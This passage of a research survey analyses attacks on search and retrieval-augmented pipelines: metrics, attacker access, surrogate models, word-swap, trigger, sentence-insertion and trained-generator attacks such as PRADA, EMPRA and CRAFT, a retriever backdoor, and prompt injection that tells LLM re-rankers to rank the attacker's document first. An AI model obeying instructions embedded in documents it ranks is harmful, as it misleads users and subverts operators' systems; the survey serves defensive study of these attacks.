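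The first two documents end up at the same rank and have the same chance at the re-ranker, but one has more than twice the other's shift. The third gets no credit, although rising one more place would have given it a shift of 98%. The metric is a reasonable measure of an attack's strength, since a document at rank 5,000 has further to climb, but a poor measure of what the attacker gains.

For distant targets, the shift gives little information beyond the success recall rate. A document that moves from beyond rank 1,000 into the top 100 has a shift of at least 90%, wherever in the top 100 it lands. Each success contributes at most 100% to the average and each failure contributes zero, so the average shift for these targets can't exceed the percentage that became candidates and should be only slightly below it.

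The published results don't follow this rule. For the hardest MS MARCO documents, which all started beyond rank 1,000, Liu and colleagues report that 50.2% became candidates and that the average shift was 51.3%. Averaging over only the successes wouldn't explain this, because the result would then be at least 90%. Either one of the numbers is wrong or Liu and colleagues calculated the shift differently from how they defined it. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason to rely on the success recall rate when the two metrics disagree.

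### Counting a climb

The usual metric for ranking attacks is the attack success rate, the percentage of target documents that the attack promotes. Bigdeli and colleagues count any strict improvement in rank, as do the experiments in *One Word is Enough* (2026), a paper on attacks that change very little text. Under this definition, moving a document from rank 95 to 94 counts the same as moving it from 95 to 1. The seller in *SCI-Defense* would count only the move to rank 1 as a success, so the "success rates" in two papers can measure different things.

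Counting any rise in rank as a success also makes chance successes likely. If an edit changed a document's score at random, the document would often move above another with a similar score. A document in last place on a frozen list can't fall any further, so any change in its rank counts as a success. Comparing an attack with random edits to the same documents would show how much of its success rate is due to chance.

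The average boost measures the size of the climb. It is the mean number of places that the target documents gain. The boosted top-k rate is the percentage of targets that the attack brings into the top k, and it best fits an attacker who wants users or a language model to see the page. (Papers often write it with a capital K, but they mean a cutoff in the re-ranker's list.)

Three hypothetical attacks show how these metrics can give conflicting results. Each attack is run on ten documents for ten different queries. Every document starts at rank 95, and k = 10.

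| What the attack does | Success rate | Average boost | Top-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves all ten documents to rank 94 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| Moves all ten documents to rank 86 | 100% | 9 | 0% |
| Moves one document to rank 5 and leaves the others | 10% | 9 | 10% |

Only the last attack places a document where a user will see it, and it has the lowest success rate. The average boost doesn't distinguish it from the second attack.

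The topic-oriented attack shows the same pattern in a real experiment. With trigger words, every target rose for at least half of its queries, and the average boost was 36.7 places. But a boost of that size only moves a document from between ranks 95 and 100 to around rank 60. The share of targets that reached the top 10, which matters far more to the shoe seller than the share that rose, was only 6.5%, and 3.3% reached the top 5.

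Starting ranks affect all of these figures. A document at rank 11 can gain at most ten places but needs only one to enter the top 10, while a document at rank 95 can gain 80 places and still be outside it. *One Word is Enough* therefore also reports success rates by starting rank, in groups of 11 to 20, 21 to 30 and so on. It excludes documents that started in the top 10 because they have little room to rise. Grouping the results makes the comparison between starting positions fairer, though a rise of one place still counts as a success.

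For attackers who want to displace other documents, *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) measures the average share of each query's set of helpful documents that an adversarial document outranks. If it outranks four out of five, it scores 80%. This metric captures the harm of placing misinformation above good advice, but it doesn't measure whether users still see the good advice. One new document lowers each document it overtakes by only one place, so it can push at most one helpful document out of the top k.

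### Success that readers would notice

An attack that moves a page to the top can still fail if the operator or a reader recognises the page as spam. Researchers therefore also measure how natural the edited text looks. They run spam detectors and grammar checkers on it, calculate its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words), or ask people whether someone has tampered with it.

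These checks can change how attacks compare. In the 2023 retrieval experiments, replacing a stretch of text with query words brought 88.1% of the easiest MS MARCO documents into the candidate set, compared with 92.3% for the specialised attack. Liu and colleagues then showed annotators 32 edited documents from each method, drawn from targets of mixed difficulty. The annotators judged only 6% of the keyword-stuffed documents to be unedited, compared with 82% of those from the specialised attack. They judged 85% of the documents that really were unedited to be so, which means they mistook some originals for edited ones.

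An attacker needs the same document to rise in the ranking and look natural, but papers usually report ranking success and naturalness as separate averages, which don't show how many documents achieve both. If 80% of documents rise and 80% look natural, the share that do both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

### Following a document to the answer

Yin and colleagues use three indicators, one for each stage between the corpus and a language model's answer. Each is 1 if the edited document passes and 0 if it doesn't:

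- Retrieval survival: after re-indexing, the document is in the retriever's top K.
- Re-ranking exposure: the re-ranker places it in the top k, which the language model reads.
- Generation success: the product's title appears in the model's answer.

In their experiments, the model recommends three products. Each indicator presupposes the one before:

generation success = 1 ⇒ re-ranking exposure = 1 ⇒ retrieval survival = 1

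The percentages can therefore only stay the same or fall from one stage to the next. Suppose a seller edits 200 product descriptions. If 160 are retrieved, the re-ranker passes 80 of those to the language model, and 60 products appear in the answers, the three rates are 80%, 40% and 30%. Dividing each rate by the previous one shows where the attack loses most. Here the re-ranker passed on half of the descriptions it received, while the model recommended three quarters of the products in its input. Someone who saw only the final 30% might blame the language model for failures at the re-ranker.

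Retrieval survival and the success recall rate both check whether a document is in the top K after the edit, but they have opposite starting points. Yin and colleagues edit documents that are already candidates, so survival is 100% before the attack, and a rate of 90% means that the edits pushed a tenth of the documents out of the top K. The success recall rate is measured on documents that start outside the candidate set, so 90% would be an excellent result for the attacker.

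A product's title can appear in the answer even if the attack failed. A language model could name a well-known product from its training data without having received the seller's description, and some products would have appeared without any edit. Re-ranking exposure helps detect the first case, because an exposure of 0 means the model never received the description and the title must have come from somewhere else. To detect the second, a researcher has to run the same query on the unedited corpus and compare the answers.

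## What the attacker can see and change

The difficulty of each goal depends on what the attacker knows about the search system and how much text they can change. Researchers state these assumptions in a threat model. Similar attacks can have very different success rates because the attacker knows more or can change more text in one paper's threat model than in another's.

### Levels of access

Wu and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full, or white-box, access has the model and all its parameters. They can compute gradients, which show how the score would change if a word's vector moved slightly, and use them to choose replacement words. An attacker with score access can't look inside the model but sees each result's relevance score. In a decision-based black-box attack, the attacker sees only the ranked list of results without scores, which is all that most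 real search engines show outsiders.

Without full access, the owner of a candidate document learns more than the owner of a document that was not retrieved. The table assumes that the system returns all K candidates.

| Access | Owner of a candidate | Owner of an unretrieved document |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Can compute its score and every rival's | Can compute the exact gap to the candidate cutoff |
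| Scores | Sees how each edit changes its score | Sees rivals' scores but not its own |
| Returned list | Sees its rank move | Sees nothing until it enters the list |

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on retrieval-augmented generation, one version of which uses the re-ranker's scores. The attacker tries several replacements for a word, records how each changes the score, and infers from the differences how to edit the text. An ordinary pipeline never runs its re-ranker on a document it hasn't retrieved, so this attacker needs a separate way to query the re-ranker.

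In the main version, the attacker downloads open-source models of the same type as the target's and attacks those instead. Nie and colleagues call this "white-box surrogate" access, but the attacker has full access only to the downloaded models. An attacker without a matching re-ranker uses one trained on MS MARCO. They report that this is good enough, but the experiment they cite removes parts of the attack's objective and doesn't compare re-rankers.

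Nie and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know how the system cuts documents into chunks before indexing them. The attacker therefore has to write text that works for several chunk sizes.

### Feedback on each edit

*PRADA* requires the attacker to see the target document's rank. The attacker picks up to 50 influential words in the document and finds a synonym for each. They then try the synonyms one at a time, query the search system after each, and keep a synonym only if the document rises in the ranking.

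Much of the attack's success comes from this feedback. The attacker normally chooses among synonyms with the help of a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the hidden one. When Wu and colleagues replaced the surrogate's guidance with random directions but kept the rank checks, the share of MS MARCO documents that moved up in the ranking fell only from 96.7% to 94.7%. When they instead removed both the rank checks and the restriction to synonyms, the share fell to 39.6%.

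The owner of a candidate needs only 50 checks with this method, but the owner of an unretrieved document can't use it. Suppose some of the 50 swaps would raise the unretrieved document's retriever score and others would lower it, and the document needs nearly all of the helpful ones and few of the others to become a candidate. No single swap has a visible effect, so an attacker who keeps only visible improvements would reject all 50. Trying every combination isn't practical either, because there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

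Even for a candidate document, feedback is slower on a real search engine than in an experiment, because each edit has to wait for re-indexing. Checking 50 edits could mean waiting for 50 crawler visits. Liu and colleagues also point out in their survey that results pages change constantly as documents come and go. A page may therefore rise after an edit for unrelated reasons.

The attacker gets feedback only on documents in the visible list, which ends at the candidate cutoff only if the system returns all K candidates. Wu and colleagues took their target documents from ranks 11 to 100 and let the attacker see those ranks. If the system had shown only ten results, the owners of these documents would have started with no more feedback than the owner of an unretrieved page.

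### Learning about the retriever from a re-ranked list

An attacker who can't track a document's rank can train a surrogate model and test edits on that. For a ranking attack, the returned lists are direct evidence of how the target ranks passages, because the re-ranker produced their order. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) train a surrogate re-ranker on pairs of passages from the same list, labelling the higher one as more relevant. A list of 100 passages contains 4,950 such pairs. The surrogate's top ten shared 77.2% of its passages with the target's.

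For a retrieval attack, the same list is only indirect evidence. If the system returns all K candidates, the attacker knows that the retriever scored every returned document at least as high as every document left out:

s(q, a) ≥ s(q, b) for every returned a and every unreturned b

But the attacker doesn't know how the retriever ordered the returned documents. In the earlier example with four documents, the user would see B, A, C if the system showed all three candidates. The attacker could correctly infer that the retriever ranked all three above D, but would be wrong to infer that it ranked B above A, because it gave A .90 and B .80.

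If the system shows only k of the K candidates, the list reveals even less. A listed document must have passed the retriever, but a missing one may have failed at either stage.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate retriever from such lists as follows:

1. Send a large set of queries to the whole pipeline and save the K results for each, in the re-ranker's order. They used MS MARCO's evaluation queries, which number 5,793 for documents and 6,837 for passages according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.
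2. For each query, label the first result relevant and the other K − 1 irrelevant. They chose one relevant result because that is about the average number per query in MS MARCO.
3. Add results from other queries as further irrelevant examples.
4. Train a BERT dual encoder to score the relevant document above the irrelevant ones.

For one query, the quantity that training reduces is

−log [ f(q, first result) / ( f(q, first result) + f(q, other results) + f(q, results of other queries) ) ]

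Here f is the surrogate's score, which is assumed to be positive. If the three scores are 6, 3 and 1, the fraction is 0.6 and the loss is about 0.51. If training changes them to 8, 1.5 and 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

The labels don't match the retriever's selections. With K = 100, 99 of the documents it selected are labelled irrelevant, and the only one labelled relevant is the document the re-ranker ranked first. The evidence about what the retriever leaves out comes from step 3, since most results for other queries aren't in this query's list.

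The surrogate was still close enough to the real model for the attack to work almost as well as with full access. The table compares attackers who see only returned lists with attackers who use the real model in place of the surrogate. The first row gives the share of targets that rose at all. The other rows give the share of mixed-difficulty targets that entered the retriever's top 100 for documents or top 1,000 for passages.

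| Study | Documents, list only | Documents, full access | Passages, list only | Passages, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 96.7% | 96.8% | 91.4% | 94.4% |
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | 69.9% | 71.1% | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| Wei and colleagues | 74.3% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

Hiding the model's parameters therefore offered little protection in these tests. Both sides of each comparison used the same attack method, so the figures measure only what the attacker loses by using a surrogate. An attacker with full access might do better with a method designed to use that access.

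The 2023 experiments also gave the attacker some advantages that an outsider might lack. The surrogate had the same dual-encoder design as the target retriever, and its training queries came from the same collection as the target's. The attack searches the corpus for the target document's nearest neighbours to push the document away from them, so the attacker needs a copy of the corpus or a good substitute. The returned lists alone don't provide this.

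Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only ten results per search. To collect more, the attacker submits each returned document as a new query, which yields up to 100 documents from 11 searches. The surrogate learns to score the original results higher than those from the follow-up searches. These labels suit a retrieval attack better than the 2023 labels do, because they treat every document on the original list as a positive example, whatever position the re-ranker gave it.

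Training the surrogate without the follow-up searches weakened the attack only slightly, from 74.3% of documents brought into the top 100 to 72.5%. The method also requires a search system that accepts an entire document as a query.

### What the attacker may change

Most ranking attacks assume that the attacker edits one page of their own. *PRADA* can change up to 50 words in a document or 20 in a passage. Wu and colleagues found that it changed 4.0% of the words in documents and 7.8% in passages, or about 15 and 6 words. Simpler methods that replaced every permitted word changed 13.0% and 24.5%. *PRADA* changes fewer words because it rejects swaps that don't improve the rank.

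In *Order-Disorder*, the attacker puts a short trigger text at the start of a passage. When Liu and colleagues tried this method on a dense retriever in 2023, they allowed it 10 tokens per document and 5 per passage, while the word-replacement attacks could change 50 words per document and 20 per passage. The trigger method did worse, but the unequal budgets may explain part of the difference.

The same budget achieves more in a ranking attack than in a retrieval attack on a distant document, because the distant document has a much larger score gap to close. Wei and colleagues argue that changing individual words is too weak for documents that start far down the ranking, so their attacker first appends another document's text, with no fixed limit on its length. Appending an average MS MARCO document would add more than 1,100 words.

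An attacker who doesn't own a suitable page may be able to edit a shared source. Wei and colleagues give the example of a corpus built from Wikipedia, and cite earlier work showing that malicious edits to Wikipedia are feasible. An edit that is live when the operator copies the site enters the corpus, even if another editor reverses it later.

Attackers can also add new documents. Nie and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert or modify a limited number of documents but cannot control users' queries or the system's models. An attacker who inserts documents can publish several versions and see which ones appear in the results. The attacker learns only whether each version appears, but that is still more feedback than the owner of a single unretrieved page gets.

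A more powerful attacker can influence how the retriever learns. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker's documents enter the training data as well as the corpus. The retriever then behaves normally unless a user's query contains a grammatical mistake, in which case it returns the attacker's passages. This attack requires access before or during training, while the others in this section change only the text that a trained model searches.

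### The dispute over imperceptibility

Most papers on ranking attacks require that people don't notice the edit. They assume that a reader, site moderator, spam filter or other checker will examine the document, and will remove, demote or distrust it on finding manipulation. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu and colleagues add that filters easily catch nonsensical text and that text which doesn't match the rest of the passage also stands out, so they require the trigger to be fluent and to fit the passage.

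Wei and colleagues, as described earlier, think it is enough for the document to be retrieved and serve the attacker's purpose.

Whether anyone can notice a change depends on where the text is. Visitors to a company's website have no earlier version to compare it with, so they may notice strange wording but not a small change in meaning. Wikipedia's editors can compare each revision with the previous one. Imperceptibility in the strict sense therefore matters most on shared sites. This is a problem for Wei and colleagues, who use Wikipedia as their example of a source that an attacker could edit. If only a language model reads the page, there may be no person to fool, though the operator can still filter the text.

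The second premise doesn't always hold either, because some attackers want readers to notice the added text. The survey describes MAWSEO, an attack on wiki search that tries to make users aware of promotional content without alarming them or triggering vandalism detection. An advertisement is useless if nobody notices it, so the attacker only needs to hide the manipulation.

Edits that pass the usual tests may also not fully preserve a document's meaning. In Wu and colleagues' tests, people judged 85% of *PRADA*'s documents to be unedited, compared with 88% of real originals. Similarity in meaning was 95.2% on an automatic measure. But when people saw each edited document alongside its original, they gave it an average of only 1.37 out of 2 for consistency of meaning, where 1 meant that a reader could still understand the original information and 2 meant complete consistency. Readers without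 the original may therefore miss changes that are obvious in a direct comparison.

Wei and colleagues don't require imperceptibility, but they still test whether their documents read naturally. They report a fluency score of 3.77 out of 5, given by the language model GPT-4o-mini, against 3.81 for the 2023 attack. The 3.81 matches the score that human annotators gave in the 2023 paper, and the other figures for that attack match too, so Wei and colleagues seem to be comparing a model's rating with a human one.

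Their worked example also reads less naturally than these scores suggest. For a query about the president of Hillsborough Community College, the appended texts are mostly dictionary-style passages, such as explanations of the verb "linger". A reader would probably find this strange, even if no sentence contained a mistake.

Nie and colleagues make their text readable for a different reason. They argue that re-rankers score coherent passages that answer the query directly higher than other passages, so their attacker starts from a passage in a neutral, encyclopedic style. Even an attacker who doesn't care about human readers may therefore need readable text to get past the re-ranker.

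Stealth requirements also affect how vulnerable a retriever appears to be. When Wei and colleagues raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.80 to 0.90, the share of passages that reached the top 1,000 fell from 64.7% to 38.4%. A test that allows only very close synonyms can underestimate the risk from attackers who have no reason to be so careful. An inserted document has no original to compare it with, so it makes more sense to test whether the text would pass the target site's checks.

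### The assumed number of candidates

Wei and colleagues consider the 2023 cutoffs of 100 and 1,000 unrealistic. They argue that systems usually retrieve only 5 to 10 documents because of delays, memory and the limited input length of language models. They cite a 2020 paper, which can't establish what current systems do. The limit on input length also restricts how many documents the language model reads (k), not how many the retriever returns (K). A retriever can pass many more documents to a re-ranker, so a K of 5 to 10 best fits systems without one.

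A smaller K makes a retrieval attack harder because the document at the cutoff has a higher score. In the four-document example, D has to beat C's .70 when K = 3 but B's .80 when K = 2. On documents of mixed difficulty, the 2023 attack brought 69.9% of targets into the top 100 but only 31.2% into the top 10. For passages, 60.5% reached the top 1,000 but only 23.7% reached the top 100.

These figures may exaggerate the effect. The attack moved each document towards groups of similar documents among all the candidates, whereas an attacker could imitate only the top ten when K = 10. Reducing K from 100 to 10 also makes the documents at retriever ranks 11 to 100 possible targets of a retrieval attack. Many of these should be easier to promote than the documents beyond rank 100 that the researchers used.

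In a ranking attack, a smaller K leaves the target fewer candidates to outrank, but an edit that lowers the target's retriever score is more likely to remove it from the candidate set. In the example, A's retriever score has to stay above D's .60 when K = 3 and above C's .70 when K = 2.

The choice of K can change which attack a study tests. Wu and colleagues took their targets from the 90 documents that the re-ranker placed at ranks 11 to 100. If the retriever had passed on only ten documents, at least 80 of those 90 would have been outside the candidate set and would have needed a retrieval attack first.

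Lowering K is different from showing fewer results. Wei and colleagues compared their attacker, who sees ten results at a time, with one who sees the full list of 100 documents but makes no follow-up searches. The first brought 75.4% of documents into the top 100, and the second brought 74.8%. Showing fewer results therefore does little to stop an attacker who can keep searching.

The main studies combine these assumptions in different ways:

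| Study | Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker may change | Must the change go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ranking | The re-ranker itself | Up to 20 tokens in a document | Only the token limit applies |
| Liu and colleagues (*Order-Disorder*) | Ranking | Returned lists, perhaps some training data | A short text at the start of a passage | Yes, it must be fluent and fit the passage |
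| Wu and colleagues | Ranking | Lists of 100, including the target's rank after each edit | Up to 50 words in a document, 20 in a passage | Yes, by readers and spam filters |
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | Retrieval | Lists of 100 documents or 1,000 passages, plus the corpus | Up to 50 words in a document, 20 in a passage | Yes |
| Nie and colleagues | Retrieval, then re-ranking | Open-source stand-ins or re-ranker scores, but not the chunk sizes | A limited number of new or modified documents | It must be readable, mainly to satisfy the re-ranker |
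| Wei and colleagues | Retrieval | Ten results per search, with repeated searches | Another document's text added to the target, plus synonyms | No, though they test fluency |

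## How attacks move a document that is already a candidate

A re-ranker processes the query and the document together, so the weight it gives each word of the document depends on the query. In the passage about Sala Baker, the word "villain" probably matters a great deal for the query "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" but very little for a query about where Baker grew up. An attacker who knows which words of a document matter for a given query can tell where a small edit will have the most effect.

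An attacker with full access can get this information from the gradient. Wang and colleagues attacked BERT re-rankers whose parameters they had, and estimated the effect of swapping one word for another as

change in score ≈ (new word's vector − old word's vector) · (gradient at the old word)

Suppose word vectors had only two numbers, the old word's vector were (0.5, 0.5) and the gradient were (2, −1). Replacing the old word with one at (1.0, 0.5) would raise the score by about 0.5 × 2 = 1, while one at (0.5, 1.0) would lower it by about 0.5. The attacker can therefore use a single gradient to estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary, without running the re-ranker on each one. The search keeps the most promising words, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the score stops improving.

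Adding three words chosen this way to the start of a short passage moved it, on average, from below rank 50 into the top three. On longer web pages, seven words produced more than 90% of the largest possible shift. Randomly chosen words had much less effect. The targets came from fixed lists of 100 documents, and Wang and colleagues don't report retrieving the edited versions again.

About half of the words that promoted a document came from the query, so these re-rankers still rank documents higher for the plain word matches that keyword stuffers relied on. Many of the other words were unrelated to the query, yet the same ones recurred across queries. They were rare in the corpus and had no strong statistical link with relevance, and Wang and colleagues do not explain their effect.

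Words added at the start of a document moved it further than words added in the middle, at the end, or even at the places with the largest gradients. Most later attacks on cross-encoders put their text at the start or try that position among others.

### Replacing words with synonyms

An outsider doesn't have the re-ranker's gradients. In *PRADA*, Wu and colleagues took them from a surrogate instead:

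1. Send queries to the search system and save the 100 results for each. Train a BERT surrogate to score the first result above the others.
2. Use the surrogate to calculate how much each token of the target document matters, and keep the most important ones.
3. Move the vectors of these tokens in the direction that reduces the hinge loss, in three steps. The new vectors usually don't belong to any real word.
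4. For each token, choose the synonym whose vector is closest to the moved one, and keep it only if it passes the rank check on the real system.

The importance score in step 2 is the squared length of the gradient:

importance of a token = ‖∂L / ∂e‖²

Here e is the token's vector and L is the hinge loss, which adds up how far the document is from outranking each rival. A high value means a small change in e would change L a lot.

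When Wu and colleagues picked the words at random but kept the other steps, 86.1% of MS MARCO documents rose in the ranking, down from 96.7%. Knowing which words matter therefore helps, but much less than the rank checks in step 4. Without those checks, the method failed for most documents.

Plain keyword repetition did nearly as well as *PRADA* on documents, raising 93.1% of them, and better on passages, raising 99.5% against *PRADA*'s 91.4%. Synonyms are, however, harder to detect. At its strictest setting, a spam detector flagged 99.4% of the documents with repeated keywords and 19.2% of *PRADA*'s.

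All these success rates count a rise of even a single place as a success, so a successful attack can still leave a passage far from the top. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?", in which *PRADA* moved a passage only from rank 91 to rank 49 by changing "minerals" to "metallurgical" and "are taking" to "are took". Wu and colleagues' annotators rarely noticed *PRADA*'s edits, but they judged long documents, in which the swapped words make up a much smaller share of the text.

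Wu and colleagues also worked with fixed lists of 100 candidates that a keyword-based retriever had selected. They do not describe repeating the retrieval with the edited text.

### Inserting a short trigger

Wang and colleagues' search usually produces words that are gibberish when read in sequence. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu and colleagues tried to make an inserted trigger readable but still effective, without access to the re-ranker. Their method, Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger (PAT), builds the trigger a few tokens at a time, using the surrogate they trained on pairs of passages. It searches for a fluent trigger that fits the text that follows and makes the surrogate rank the target passage above another passage, the "anchor".

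The attack relies on transfer, meaning text that fools the surrogate should also fool the real re-ranker. Unlike *PRADA*, it doesn't need to check the target's rank after each change. It aims to improve the passage's rank from the re-ranker, but its objective doesn't require the altered passage to be retrieved again.

The readability requirements rule out many of the strongest triggers. *EMPRA* compared Wang and colleagues' unrestricted triggers with PAT's, allowing each method to add up to 12 tokens. The unrestricted triggers moved 81.3% of mid-ranked passages into the top ten, while PAT's moved 30.6%. But a classifier trained to spot badly formed English flagged 94% of the unrestricted triggers and only 53% of PAT's.

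PAT also depends heavily on a good surrogate. When Bigdeli and colleagues replaced the surrogate trained on the target's own results with a BERT model trained on other data, only 51.1% of PAT's passages rose in rank and only 2.7% reached the top ten. Most of the passages that didn't rise fell, so PAT did little better than chance.

### Moving sentences towards the query

*EMPRA* (Embedding Perturbation Rank Attack) adds a new sentence to the document and leaves the original text unchanged. It makes the new sentence from one of the document's own sentences. It turns that sentence into a vector and moves the vector in small steps towards the vector of an anchor text, which can be the query, the top-ranked document or the most similar sentence in that document. After each step, a second model turns the vector back into words. A limit on the size of the movement keeps the new sentence close in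 meaning to the old one.

This produces one new sentence for each pair of original sentence and anchor. The program tries each of them at every position in the document and keeps the version with the highest value of

α · (coherence with the surrounding text) + (1 − α) · (relevance to the query)

A BERT model estimates the coherence, and a ranking model other than the target estimates the relevance. Bigdeli and colleagues set α, the weight on coherence, to 0.5, but any value up to 0.95 worked about equally well. The attack weakened only at α = 1, when relevance no longer counted.

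For each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries, BM25 retrieved 1,000 passages, and a small cross-encoder called MiniLM re-ranked all of them. The attackers then targeted five passages from ranks 51 to 100 of the re-ranked list and the five from ranks 996 to 1,000. The attack moved 95.6% of the first group and 64.9% of the second into the top ten.

The result therefore depends on K = 1,000. With K = 100, the re-ranker would not have scored 900 of these passages, which may include many of the targets. *EMPRA* also doesn't mention running BM25 again on the edited passages, so the 95.6% rests on the assumption that they all remain candidates.

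Bigdeli and colleagues tested the earlier methods on the same list, along with IDEM, a method from 2023. In IDEM, a language model writes up to 500 sentences connecting the document to the query, and the attacker inserts the best one. The table gives the share of targets from ranks 51 to 100 that reached the top ten. The last column gives the share of a small sample that the English classifier flagged. The classifier also flagged 22% of the unedited passages.

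| Method | Surrogate trained on the target's results | Surrogate trained on other data | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRADA* | 3.5% | 1.9% | 69% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 2.7% | 53% |
| Wang and colleagues' triggers | 81.3% | 43.4% | 94% |
| IDEM | 87.4% | 65.3% | 28% |
| *EMPRA* | 95.6% | 74.3% | 28% |
| The query itself, pasted at the start | 86.9% | 86.9% | 53% |

The last row needs no surrogate, so its two results are the same. Pasting the query beat every method in the table except *EMPRA* and IDEM, and it beat those two when their surrogate was trained on other data. Bigdeli and colleagues present *EMPRA* as independent of any particular surrogate. It works with several, but its best result required the target's rankings for 6,837 queries. With rankings for 200 queries, the share fell to 83.1%, and with four models trained on other data it ranged from 74.3% to 85.2%.

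So an attacker without a good surrogate would have gained more places by pasting in the query. *EMPRA* would have disguised the attack better, since a filter can easily search for an exact copy of a query. The classifier's results support this, but the human test adds little evidence. Two annotators judged 59% of *EMPRA*'s passages to be free of manipulation, compared with 50% of the originals, which suggests that they were mostly guessing.

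### Training a language model to write the sentence

The methods above search for new text for each document. CRAFT, which Bigdeli and colleagues presented in *Led to Mislead* in May 2026, instead trains a language model in three stages to write text that moves a document in the ranking.

In the first, a model with no special training for this task reads the query, the target passage and the five top-ranked passages, and proposes sentences to add to the target. The attacker inserts each sentence at various positions, and the re-ranker returns the new rank. If no sentence brings the passage into the top ten, the model receives its best attempts and tries again, up to five times. The sentences must not answer the query or contain it, but they must include at least five key terms from the query and the top passages, or close equivalents.

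In the second stage, a language model learns to reproduce the most successful sentences. In the third, it writes several sentences for each passage and learns from pairs of them. The preferred sentence, s⁺, brought the passage into the top ten. The rejected one, s⁻, came closest among those that failed. Training reduces

−log σ( β [ log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻) ] )

where π is the probability that the model would write the sentence, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. With β = 1, the loss is about 0.69 if the model finds both sentences equally likely. It falls to about 0.13 once the difference in log-probability reaches 2. Pairing a success with a near miss forces the model to learn what makes the small difference between them.

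On MS MARCO, this third stage greatly increased the share of targets that the better of two versions of CRAFT moved into the top ten. The share rose from 25.6% after the second stage to 44.5% after the third for targets from ranks 51 to 100, and from 9.2% to 22.2% for targets from ranks 996 to 1,000.

At first sight, CRAFT looks much weaker than *EMPRA* with its 95.6%. But in the new test, *EMPRA* managed only 43.5%. One likely reason is the choice of queries. Of the 200 MS MARCO test queries, 125 were ones for which the first stage of CRAFT had failed to produce any sufficiently successful example, so the test contained an unusually large share of difficult queries. On two other query sets, from the TREC evaluations of 2019 and 2020, both methods did far better:

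| Starting rank and query set | *EMPRA* in the top ten | CRAFT in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 51–100, MS MARCO | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| 51–100, TREC 2019 | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| 51–100, TREC 2020 | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| 996–1,000, MS MARCO | 10.7% | 22.2% |
| 996–1,000, TREC 2019 | 44.2% | 56.9% |
| 996–1,000, TREC 2020 | 44.6% | 53.8% |

Training barely changed the chance that a passage from the middle of the list would reach the top ten, but it helped with passages at the very bottom, which are usually about a different topic. CRAFT's sentences were shorter than *EMPRA*'s, at about 20 tokens against 27 to 33, and spam detectors flagged them less often.

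Bigdeli and colleagues had a language model sort 200 failed attacks by their most likely cause. Among passages from ranks 51 to 100, the most common cause was redundancy, where the added sentence repeated what the passage already said. Among those from the bottom of the list, 67 of 100 failed because the sentence and the passage were on different topics. For example, adding a sentence about Venus to a passage on processing times at disability offices wasn't enough to make it look relevant to a query about the length of a day on Venus. The re-ranker is a cross-encoder that reads the added sentence together with the rest of the passage, so a relevant sentence doesn't always outweigh an irrelevant text.

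CRAFT uses the re-ranker to choose the best version of each new document, which contradicts the claim in *Led to Mislead* that CRAFT needs no access to the target system after training. An attacker without that access would have to choose with a surrogate or pick one sentence blindly, and the published success rates don't cover either case. The candidate lists again came from BM25's top 1,000, and the paper mentions no second retrieval.

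### Re-rankers that follow instructions

Bigdeli and colleagues also tried CRAFT's sentences on RankZephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters that takes 20 passages at a time and outputs their order. On the MS MARCO queries, only 19.0% of the targets from ranks 51 to 100 reached its top ten, less than half the share for the MiniLM cross-encoder. The older methods PRADA and PAT raised only about a quarter of their targets, and the average target fell slightly in the ranking.

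Language-model re-rankers can be attacked in a different way, called prompt injection. Unlike a cross-encoder, which can only output a score, a language model receives its task in words. The operator's instructions, the query and the candidate documents reach it as one text, with no firm barrier between the instructions and the documents, so the model may follow a sentence in a document that reads like an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to make the document look relevant to any query, and so needs neither a surrogate nor a list of important words.

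How an injected instruction can affect the ranking depends on how the operator uses the model:

- In pairwise ranking, the model sees two documents and picks the more relevant one. The system combines many such choices into an order.
- In setwise ranking, it picks the best document from a small set.
- In listwise ranking, it receives a list and writes out the whole order.

In all three schemes, the injected document is part of the model's input when it evaluates rival documents, so the instruction can also affect how it evaluates them.

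A 2025 study by Qian and colleagues introduced two kinds of prompt injection. One replaces the task by telling the model to name the attacker's document as the most relevant. The other keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the attacker's document qualifies. In February 2026, Yin, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments and extended them to more models in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*.

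They gave each model two documents in the pairwise scheme and four in the others, and recorded its choice. They then added the injection to a document the model had not chosen. The attack succeeded if the model now chose that document or ranked it first. The table gives success rates on the TREC 2019 queries with the injection at the end of the document. It leaves out the task-replacing attack on listwise ranking, for which Yin and colleagues had to correct an error in the original prompt.

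| Model | Pairwise, new task | Pairwise, new criterion | Setwise, new task | Setwise, new criterion | Listwise, new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
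| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 5.3% | no valid output |

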